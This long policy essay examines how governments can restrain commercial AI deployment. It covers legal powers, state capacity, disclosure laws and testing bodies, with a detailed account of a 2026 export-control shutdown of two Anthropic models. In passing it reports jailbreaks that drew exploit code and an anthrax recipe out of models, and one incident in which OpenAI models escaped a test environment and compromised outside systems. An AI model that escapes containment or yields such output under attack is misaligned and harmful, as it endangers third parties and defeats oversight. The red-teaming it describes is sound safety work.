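# What Governments Need in Order to Restrain Commercial AI Deployment

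## What it means for a state to restrain a commercial technology

Governments have long blocked or delayed the sale of products. Medicines agencies reject drugs, aviation authorities ground aircraft, and nuclear regulators withhold operating licences. Like these technologies, artificial intelligence (AI) attracts heavy private investment and could harm people who never bought it. Companies that build AI systems recover their investment by selling access to them, so even a few months' delay reduces their revenue and may lose them customers to a rival. A government that wants to delay a system, withdraw it, or limit who may buy it needs a law that allows this, people who understand the system, the freedom to refuse the company, and the patience to hold out once complaints begin.

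A state restrains a commercial technology when it causes a firm to change what it deploys, when, or to whom. A company that postpones a product because its own engineers found a fault has not been restrained by the state. A fine is not restraint if the company pays it and keeps selling the product unaltered, and neither is a law that requires only what every firm already does. Restraint can occur without an official order, as when a firm drops a feature at the design stage because it expects a refusal. Restraint is hard to count because such decisions may leave no trace, and because firms like to present forced delays as their own prudence while ministers like to take credit for delays that firms had already planned. The best evidence is usually a comparison of what the firm deploys under the rule with what it had planned before, or with what it sells in a country that has no such rule.

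Deployment means making an AI system available for use, whether by sale, subscription, public release, or internal use that affects outsiders. Development is the earlier work of collecting data, training the model, and testing it. A state can control deployment while leaving development largely alone, and Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, uses genetically modified crops as a precedent. When these crops reached farming in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks to health and ecosystems, and who had to demonstrate safety before release. Research continued, and governments did not try to match the pace of the biotechnology firms or set up rival research programmes. The line between development and deployment is less clear for AI, because a company can use a model internally on tasks that affect outsiders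 long before it has any customers. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, a later government order cannot recall the copies.

### State capacity and independence

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out the policies it has adopted, through staff, money, information and legal reach. A statute alone does not supply it. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, complains that American legislatures pass laws that governments then fail to implement. In one of her examples, a technology unit at the Pentagon held a contest in 2017 to find security flaws in its software, and the winner, who beat 600 other researchers, applied for a job there. A personnel officer rejected him because the officer could not match the programming terms on his résumé to the job description. He was advised to sell computers in a shop for a few years and try again, and he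 got the job only after senior officials intervened repeatedly. Pahlka is writing about the government's own use of technology, not its control of companies, but an AI regulator may have to recruit through the same kind of office.

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) explains such cases by distinguishing two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann's example is the Red Queen, who can have anyone nearby beheaded but has trouble reaching people out of her sight. Medieval European states had little of either power. Ancient empires had much despotic and little infrastructural power, the Soviet Union had a good deal of both, and today's capitalist democracies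 have great infrastructural power and little despotic power. They can, for instance, tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

Mann writes that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weak groups but "feeble in relation to dominant groups". A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, looks more like a dominant group than like a taxpayer, so a modern democracy may struggle to control one. Mann also allows that a state with enormous infrastructural power may be a mere instrument of forces outside it. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), a later article on his work, adds that infrastructural power is reciprocal, so firms also gain from it.

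So capacity needs independence beside it. Regulatory independence is a regulator's freedom to decide against the firms it oversees and against politicians who favour them. The obvious way to get it is to keep officials away from the industry, and the sociologist Peter Evans explains why this fails. Evans (1995), in *Embedded Autonomy*, compared how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. The effective arrangement, to which Korea came closest, joined two things that seem to conflict. Officials won their posts on merit and made long careers in the service, which gave them a common purpose of their own. They also had dense, regular ties to the firms. Officials with autonomy alone would lack intelligence about the industry and could not rely on private firms to carry policy out; officials with the ties alone could not rise above the interests of the companies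 they dealt with. (When regulation does slide over to the industry's interest, political scientists speak of regulatory capture.)

Evans was studying how states promote an industry, so his lesson only partly applies to restraining one. Firms have a reason to talk to officials who promote them, but they have a reason to be careful what they reveal to a regulator that can stop a product. He also found that restrictive rule-making in Brazil and India used up scarce state capacity. That finding concerns industrial growth rather than safety, but restraining AI will also take up a regulator's staff and attention. His most useful warning is that officials lost leverage over local firms once those firms had grown strong enough to attract foreign partners such as IBM and depended less on the state. Evans suggests that ties to several social groups, including labour, may hold up better than ties to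 industry alone. For an AI regulator, that could mean learning about a system from hospitals, unions and outside researchers as well as from the company that sells it.

### How commercial pressure reaches a government

The most visible pressure is direct influence on officials and lawmakers. Culpepper and Thelen (2020) report in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* that internet companies spent $50 million on lobbying in the United States in 2017, three times as much as in 2009. Companies also supply legislators with information, which matters most when legislators have few other sources.

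Firms have structural power because governments depend on their investment, jobs or services, and this power works without any lobbying. "The Market as Prison" (1982), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, is the classic statement of the idea and is reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers's *The Political Economy*. Lindblom argues that a government can command its officials but can only induce business people to invest and hire. Any reform that business people dislike weakens the inducement, so they invest less and hire fewer people. They do this as prudent managers, without needing to conspire or intend a punishment. The voters who lose their jobs then vote out the politicians in office, not the executives. Lindblom calls this an "automatic punishing recoil", and he thinks that anticipation of a reform can be enough to set it off. In his own town, fumes from a chemical plant irritated people's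 eyes, but neither the town nor the state would act, for fear that the plant would move elsewhere.

Lindblom himself says that the mechanism represses change without wholly stopping it, and that business people often predict ruin from rules they know they can live with. The political scientist David Vogel objected, as Culpepper and Thelen recount, that business does not always get what it wants. Later scholars answered by treating structural power as something that varies between countries, periods and firms. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke (2014) found that large American banks could not defy their regulators during the 2008 rescues, because their future income depended on the American market. In Britain, a single bank blocked the government's preferred plan for recapitalising the whole industry. An AI company can threaten to move its headquarters or build its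 next data centre abroad, but it cannot take a country's customers with it, so a government with a large market should have more leverage than one that merely hosts the laboratory.

The threat to leave works because states compete for investment. Lindblom's town had reason to fear losing its plant because another state would have taken it. The easier it is for a business to relocate, the more political influence it has, according to the politics site Good Authority. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points to Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7% of national output in 2024, and argues that this kind of dependence could let AI firms deter strict oversight by threatening to leave. Governments that see AI as a contest with a rival power may also loosen their rules without any such threat, so that their own companies can move faster.

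Companies can also gain influence over governments through public support, which older theories missed and Culpepper and Thelen call platform power. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their own services if a regulation goes against them, so Lindblom's recoil explains little of the deference they enjoy. Politicians instead fear angering users who have built the service into their daily lives. These users tend to side with a cheap or free platform, whereas people who depend on an electricity monopoly want the state to check it because it could raise their bills. Companies can call on this loyalty. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* describes how Google used its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. Culpepper and Thelen say the alliance can break when an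 event shows that users and the company want different things, or when people start to think as citizens rather than consumers, as happened to Facebook over privacy and elections.

Their article predates the AI assistants that people now use for work and study, and whether it applies to them depends partly on how easily users can switch. If users can move to a rival assistant in an afternoon, an order against one company disrupts them little, but an order against a whole class of systems would meet the full resistance.

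### Five tests

Put together, these arguments give five questions to ask of any government that says it will restrain AI deployment.

1. **Can it order a stop?** Some public body must have the legal power to suspend, restrict or withdraw a system, or to refuse it before release.
2. **Can it see and judge the system?** The firm always knows more about its product than the regulator does (economists call this information asymmetry), and officials need both access and skill to narrow the gap.
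3. **Can it decide against the firm?** This is independence, from the company and from the company's friends in government.
4. **Can it make the order hurt?** Defiance has to cost the firm more than compliance, and the firm has to believe that the government would go through with it.
5. **Can it keep the rule in force?** An order has to outlast lawsuits, elections, unhappy users and offers from other countries.

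Suppose a company sells an assistant that tells patients how much of a medicine to take, and hospitals begin to report wrong doses. The health regulator wants the product off the market until the company has repaired it. In each of the following cases the regulator fails, and patients keep getting wrong doses. If the law gives it no power to suspend the product, it can only write a letter, even if it knows the exact error rate. If it has the power but not the skill, it cannot tell whether the assistant is wrong once in fifty answers or once in fifty thousand, and the company's lawyers persuade a judge to lift the order. If it lacks independence, the agency head doesn't act on damning evidence because the minister has asked for a delay until the company opens its new data centre. If the maximum penalty is $200,000 a month and the product earns $5 million, the company pays and keeps selling.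 If the regulator lacks only endurance, the suspension works for six weeks, but then clinics that relied on the assistant protest, parliament passes an exemption, and the product returns unrepaired.

Averaging the five would therefore mislead, and so can indices that give a whole country one score for state capacity, since a state may collect taxes well and test AI systems badly. A state can partly compensate for weakness in one of the five, but not for its absence. The crop regulators in Kim's account made up for some of their ignorance by putting the burden of proof on the applicant, but they still needed someone who could read the evidence. Pressure can also take effect early, since a legislature that expects to lose investment may never draft the stop power, and then there will be no refused order to cite as evidence.

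### Lost control or missing will

Some people believe that states have already lost control of this industry. Kim argues this from history. American government agencies set the research agenda and defined the protocols of the early internet, and private firms worked within that framework. With large AI models, private laboratories built the framework. By Stanford University's count, nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 came from industry. Governments that take no part in building the framework lose influence over the technology and sight of where it is going, and even the laboratories discover what a model can do only after they have built it. Singh and Reuel add that companies make oversight harder by keeping their models closed. OpenAI, for example, declined to disclose the size, architecture or training data of GPT-4.

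Others hold that states still have decisive legal power and lack only the will to use it. Singh and Reuel write that a government could ban a product, impose heavy fines, break up a monopoly, require outside safety evaluations, or restrict the supply of chips. A government could also threaten AI companies' electricity supply, since they often draw power from state-owned grids and the International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to need about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. The American banks of 2008 also support this view, since they were large and rich and yielded to the government.

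Kim's evidence bears mostly on the second test. Private ownership of a model makes it harder to understand but does not prevent a legislature from forbidding its sale, and Kim names conditions that governments can still set, such as terms for the use of AI in public services, credit and employment. But listing possible measures does not show that governments have used them. Saying that governments lack "only the will" also understates the difficulty, since Lindblom argues that officials who use their powers may lose their posts. Some governments, moreover, want the industry to grow, so they subsidise their AI companies and give them priority access to chips and energy.

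Loss of control and lack of will would lead to different failures. If states have lost control, there should be cases in which a company ignored a government order backed by serious penalties. If they lack the will, governments should already have the legal powers but have issued few orders under them.

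## Choosing the legal power and the point of control

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched off its two newest systems for all customers worldwide because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to restrict them. No US statute makes an agency responsible for approving or recalling AI models. The department used export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign buyers. A government that wants the power to order a stop can write a new law or use an existing one. Its choice affects how fast it can act, who has to prove what, and how many skilled people it needs.

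### Five kinds of power

Under pre-market approval, a firm may not sell a product until a public body approves it. Disclosure duties let the firm sell but require it to publish or report certain facts. Liability lets people sue after they are harmed. A sector licence is permission to practise a trade such as banking or medicine, and the body that grants it can set conditions on the AI its licensees use. Governments can also issue emergency orders under laws written for other purposes.

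| Power | Who has to prove what | How fast it works | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-market approval | The firm: that the product is safe, before any sale | Blocks sales from the start, though a review can take months or years | A clear boundary around the products it covers, and enough expert reviewers to keep up |
| Disclosure duties | Nobody proves safety; the firm has to publish and report | Reports arrive in hours or days, but sales continue | A small office to read the reports, and lawyers to pursue firms that stay silent |
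| Liability | The injured person: that the product caused the harm | Years, and only after the harm | Working courts, but few officials |
| Sector licences | The licensed user: that its practice is sound | Quick where a regulator already exists | Sector regulators who know enough about AI |
| Emergency order under another law | At first hardly anyone; later the firm has to earn its way back | Hours | A broad statute to issue the order, and technical skill to know when to lift it |

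The burden of proof matters a great deal for AI. Nobody fully knows what a new model can do when it is released, so whoever bears the burden will often fail to meet it. An approval requirement puts that burden on the firm, but it also requires the most work from the state. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, notes that lawmakers would have to define a new agency's jurisdiction and probably transfer projects and duties to it from existing agencies.

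The physicist Steven Koonin doubts that approval would work at all. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he argues that formal safety tests before release are unlikely to be effective because there are so many risks, a model has so many uses, and the technology moves so quickly. This is a good objection to any test meant to certify a model as safe for everything, but it has less force against a narrow test, such as whether a model can break into a computer network without help.

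Sector licences avoid the problem by regulating the use of a model rather than the model itself. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, favours this approach, together with independent testing, in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A health regulator already knows what a wrong dose does to a patient. But sector licensing can do little about a model that helps a stranger attack a power company, because the attacker has no licence to revoke.

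### Two drug laws

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked both under rules that put the burden of proof on the agency and under rules that put it on the company. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, and the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, the company had to show that a new drug was safe, but its application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, thought the evidence was weak. She returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and kept doing so while the company complained to her superiors. She did not know that the drug harmed fetuses, but the law allowed her to delay the application while she had unanswered questions, including one about nerve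 damage in British patients.

In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to missing and shortened limbs in newborns. The drug had harmed some 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States. Some of these occurred because Richardson-Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors as an "investigational" drug, which the law barely controlled. An AI developer that gives an unapproved model to selected partners would be using a similar gap in the law.

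In 1962 Congress required companies to prove effectiveness as well as safety through controlled studies, and ended the rule that let a drug reach the market if the FDA failed to answer in time. It also gave the agency authority over trials. The FDA did not have enough staff for this work, and it turned to the National Academy of Sciences for help in re-examining more than 3,000 drugs that had entered the market since 1938. German families, meanwhile, had to rely on the courts, and the manufacturer agreed to a settlement only in 1970.

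By contrast, the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 let companies sell most dietary supplements without approval. To remove one from sale, the FDA had to show that it presented a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The act followed an industry campaign against tighter rules that the FDA was considering in the early 1990s. Shops urged customers to write to Congress, and a television advertisement showed armed agents raiding the actor Mel Gibson's home over his vitamins.

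Ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss, tested that law. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997, but congressional auditors criticised the evidence and the agency withdrew much of the proposal in 2000. One large seller, Metabolife, had received more than 13,000 customer complaints and had no legal duty to hand them over. In 2003 a professional baseball player who had been taking ephedra died. The FDA banned it the next year and had to defend the ban in court until 2006.

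Besides the burden of proof, the two cases differed in how easily injuries could be traced to the product. Thalidomide caused rare, unmistakable injuries, whereas the heart attacks and strokes doctors saw in ephedra users also happen to people who have never taken it. Most harms from AI will probably also be hard to trace to one product, so a regulator that has to prove causation will be slow. Critics of the 1962 law answer that requiring approval keeps useful drugs from patients for years, and an approval law for AI would likewise delay useful products.

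### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order on frontier models. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the order invited developers to show certain models to the government for a review of up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no mandatory licensing. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who work on cyberdefence. According to HSF Kramer, the government had seen a preview.

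Then Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the administration then gave Anthropic an ultimatum. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jassy was among several technology leaders who had raised concerns that week, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also sells its own AI models, so its motives are hard for outsiders to judge.

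Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic received a formal letter at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports that the letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal charges.

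David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety when it refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and previously known. The company later reported that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government has published no comparable analysis.

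#### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can use one to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This one covered every foreign national anywhere, which was unprecedented.

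The letter relied on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter did not explain which of these uses the models served or why the restriction also covered everyone else.

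The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule normally applies to things like source code. A Fable 5 user types a request and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up the model. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it has written that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

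The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is not enough, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more favorable to the government and found the authority plausible on its face. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

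#### From foreign nationals to everyone

The order let American citizens and permanent residents keep using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the only sure way to comply was to block everyone. The restriction also covered the company's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could deny access to some of the researchers needed to repair the model.

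The shutdown also affected other governments. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the loss of access. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, chose to negotiate and never asked a judge to rule on whether the order was lawful.

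On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the entities on an attached list. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 American organisations regained access, including operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first because the government could name its users.

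The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks itself, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless programming requests.

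Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, which counts against the view that states have already lost control of this industry. But this is only one case, involving a company based in the United States, so it is weak evidence of what other governments could do.

### Speed against procedure

In the same month, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to. It gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, Reuters reported in a story carried by CNA. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's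 spread if they do not follow the voluntary route, according to S&P Global (2026).

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) describes how American presidents increasingly regulate the economy through their own powers over emergencies, national security and foreign affairs. Courts review such action less strictly than agency rules, and it is exempt from most of the procedure that slows agencies down. The paper concludes that it is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary rule-making. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies the term "presidential regulation" to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI.

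The term fits a little loosely, because the Commerce Department issued the order under a statute and the President did not act in his own name, but the weaknesses are much the same. The export-control law exempts the department from most of the usual rules on consultation and judicial review. Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place or was required, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally help review a licence application. The public learned the letter's wording only because Bloomberg published it four days later. According to Jotwell's review of their article, Meyer and Sitaraman also object that a president acting in this way chooses which outside interests to hear. In June those interests included at least one company that sells competing models. Kessler declined to confirm the reports about Jassy and said that the order rested on the government's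 own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call".

There is still a serious case for acting quickly. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that, if officials believe a jailbreak could put dangerous capabilities in foreign hands, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. The order came three days after Fable 5 went on sale, whereas the FDA took seven years to go from its first proposal on ephedra to a ban. Even with pre-market approval, the government would still have needed an emergency power, because it had already looked at the model before release and Amazon's finding was new.

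That argument supports acting on the first day without full proof, but it does not explain why, more than two weeks later, the government had still not published its reasons or told companies with similar models whether they would be next. A statute could allow an immediate suspension that lapses after, say, two weeks unless the agency publishes its grounds and defends them before a judge. Anthropic has asked for a roughly similar law that would let the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts, although the company has an obvious interest in how such a law is written. Other developers seem to have reached a similar view. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relays a Politico report that executives who had wanted deregulation now want formal rules.

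A government that applies an old law to AI also risks having a court block that use. If Anthropic had sued and won, the Commerce Department would have had no quick way to restrict the next model. In May 2025, the department had rescinded the rule that put model weights on the export-control list.

### Disclosure as the low-demand alternative

A state that cannot yet judge AI models can still require developers to disclose information about them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries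 of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries inform the state about models that have no customers yet and that outsiders would otherwise know nothing about. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

The developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar plan but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets up a dedicated office to enforce it.

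Neither law requires the state to decide whether a model is safe. A few officials can receive the reports, and the firm does the costly work of assessing its own system. A false or missing statement is also much easier to prove in court than a dangerous model. But the state learns mainly what the firm has chosen to measure, and it cannot stop a release because it dislikes the answer. (Some states have gone on to require outside audits.)

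How a law defines an incident affects which events companies must report. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that OpenAI told the European AI Office and the public, and cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such an event. Most of the incidents on California's list involve death, bodily injury or catastrophe, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify.

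Disclosure is most useful to a government that can also act on what it learns. Metabolife had received thousands of complaints that would have helped the FDA if it had seen them years earlier. In 2006, two years after the ephedra ban, Congress required supplement makers to report serious harm.

### Where to apply the rule

The same power can work very differently depending on the point of control, the place in the supply chain where the government applies it.

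The developer is the obvious point of control. Frontier developers know their models best, and one that keeps its weights on its own servers can stop serving a model the same day. There are also few enough of them for a regulator with a small staff to oversee. However, a government may be unable to compel a developer based abroad.

Cloud providers can fill part of that gap. Customers could reach Fable 5 directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic had to restore those routes separately in July. A country can order a provider on its territory to stop hosting a foreign model or renting computers to its developer. But the provider may not know what its customer is doing. Koonin argues that training a model of 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster looks the same as forecasting the weather. Cloud companies that report on a developer may also be its investors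 or rivals, as Amazon was in June.

App stores reach consumers, and Apple and Google run the main ones on most phones outside China. The United States tried to use app stores to restrict the video app TikTok, under a 2024 law that exposed them and hosting companies to fines of up to $5,000 per user. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025 but restored it within a month, after the new administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. Restricting AI through app stores is weaker still, because people can open an assistant in a web browser and businesses connect their software directly to the model.

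Sector regulators already have authority over business users, who know what the system is for, but there are a great many of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* sets out what the June order could mean for a company that used the models. The company might have to find every internal tool, automated agent and sales platform that might send requests to them, work out which foreign employees or contractors could reach those tools, and check whether another supplier was still passing requests through. A regulator that applied its rule only to business users would have to check such work in thousands of firms.

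When a fault matters in only one setting, such as wrong doses from a medical assistant, a rule for hospitals is quicker and does not affect other users. If the danger is that anyone might misuse the model, the rule has to apply to the model's developer or hosts, because people who intend harm will not voluntarily submit to supervision.

### Published weights

Everything so far assumes that someone can switch the model off. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The June order took effect without one because the weights were on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the file and run the model on their own machines without further contact with the developer. Koonin notes that such files can be sent across the world in seconds and that running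 them leaves no outward sign. A government can order the developer to take down its copy and press hosting sites to do the same, but it has no list of the people who already have copies.

Publishing a model's weights also makes safeguards easier to remove. Anthropic blocked the reported jailbreak by adding a filter, a separate AI system that inspects requests to Fable 5 on the company's side. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave such a filter out. Publication may even remove the legal power, since American export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation.

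How much this weakens an order against a closed model depends on how soon an open one catches up. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, most of them open, trailed American ones by an average of seven months. Both figures come from general benchmark scores, so the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. There may have been no gap for the behaviour that prompted the June order, since Anthropic's list of models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration includes Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

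A few months can still be useful if defenders spend them fixing the flaws the new model can find, which was the purpose of giving Mythos 5 to selected partners first. After an open model reaches the same level, a government can still forbid hospitals and banks from using it and order domestic cloud providers not to host it. These measures will restrain law-abiding businesses, but not an attacker who has a copy. To stop a dangerous open model outright, the government has to act before the developer publishes it, which requires either a law requiring approval before release, or both an early warning and an order that takes effect the same day.

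## Building the ability to inspect and test AI systems

A government can stop a dangerous model before release only if its officials find out in time what the model can do. They need the model itself, people who can test it by attacking it, computers to run it on, secure offices and networks, and reports of what goes wrong after release. The government can buy some of these, but it has to borrow others or get them from the developer by agreement or by law.

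| What inspectors need | Can the state buy it? | Can it borrow it? | Can it compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before release | No, only what is already on sale | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, with a law that makes access a condition of sale |
| Skilled testers | Yes, within public pay limits | Yes, from universities, security agencies and testing firms | No |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes, from national research computers | In part, by making the developer run tests at its own cost |
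| Secure facilities | Yes | Yes, from intelligence agencies | In part, by making the developer admit inspectors |
| Incident reports | No | Some, from developers and outside researchers | Yes, with a reporting law such as California's |

Testing AI systems takes skill. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute trying to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot declined, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AI agents, which carry out many steps without further prompting, are harder to check because somebody has to go through those steps. Sayash Kapoor, who has co-written a paper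 on testing agents, says in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a huge mistake it made on the way.

The computing power used in a test affects its result as well as its speed. The UK institute warned in July that officials should always read an estimate of a model's hacking ability together with the computing budget behind it, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An inspector who can afford only short runs may pass a model that could show much greater hacking ability when run by a richer attacker.

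### What the testing bodies have

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, though The New York Times puts its entire staff at roughly 100. It advertises most research posts at between £65,000 and £145,000. Its budget comes to about £660,000 per technical employee, several times the top of that range, so it must spend much of the money on other things, such as grants, policy staff and the tests themselves. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some of them call a government "tour of duty". Because people on such tours eventually leave, the institute has to keep recruiting.

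The UK's AI Security Institute recruits from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after he joined. Hiring from industry can compromise a regulator, as researchers who study the "revolving door" have long argued, but a testing body that refused to hire from the laboratories would have few experienced people to choose from.

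The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the center's budget at $11 million and the request for the next financial year at $28 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money for NIST, gives the center's current budget as $10 million. Either figure is about an eighth of the British budget. Assuming one employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $11 million pays for 44 people and leaves nothing for computers.

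Ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, close to the British ceiling, but the American centre has fewer candidates to choose from. Its careers page on the NIST website lists US citizenship and in-person work as requirements, and the citizenship requirement excludes the many foreign researchers in American laboratories. The hiring rules that kept out the Pentagon's contest winner are another obstacle. Pahlka describes a pilot that partly addressed this by having specialists assess candidates instead of personnel officers, which led to better hires. She adds that the law already allowed this, although many officials believed it did not.

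CAISI's problem is the number and standing of its staff more than their quality. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people in Washington widely credit it with some of the city's strongest technical talent. IFP, a think tank, writes that policymakers get few briefings on the security of AI systems, and that those briefings are bland, because there are too few experts to prepare them. The President's AI Action Plan assigns CAISI to fill this gap, but IFP argues that the assignment alone does not equip the centre to do it. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

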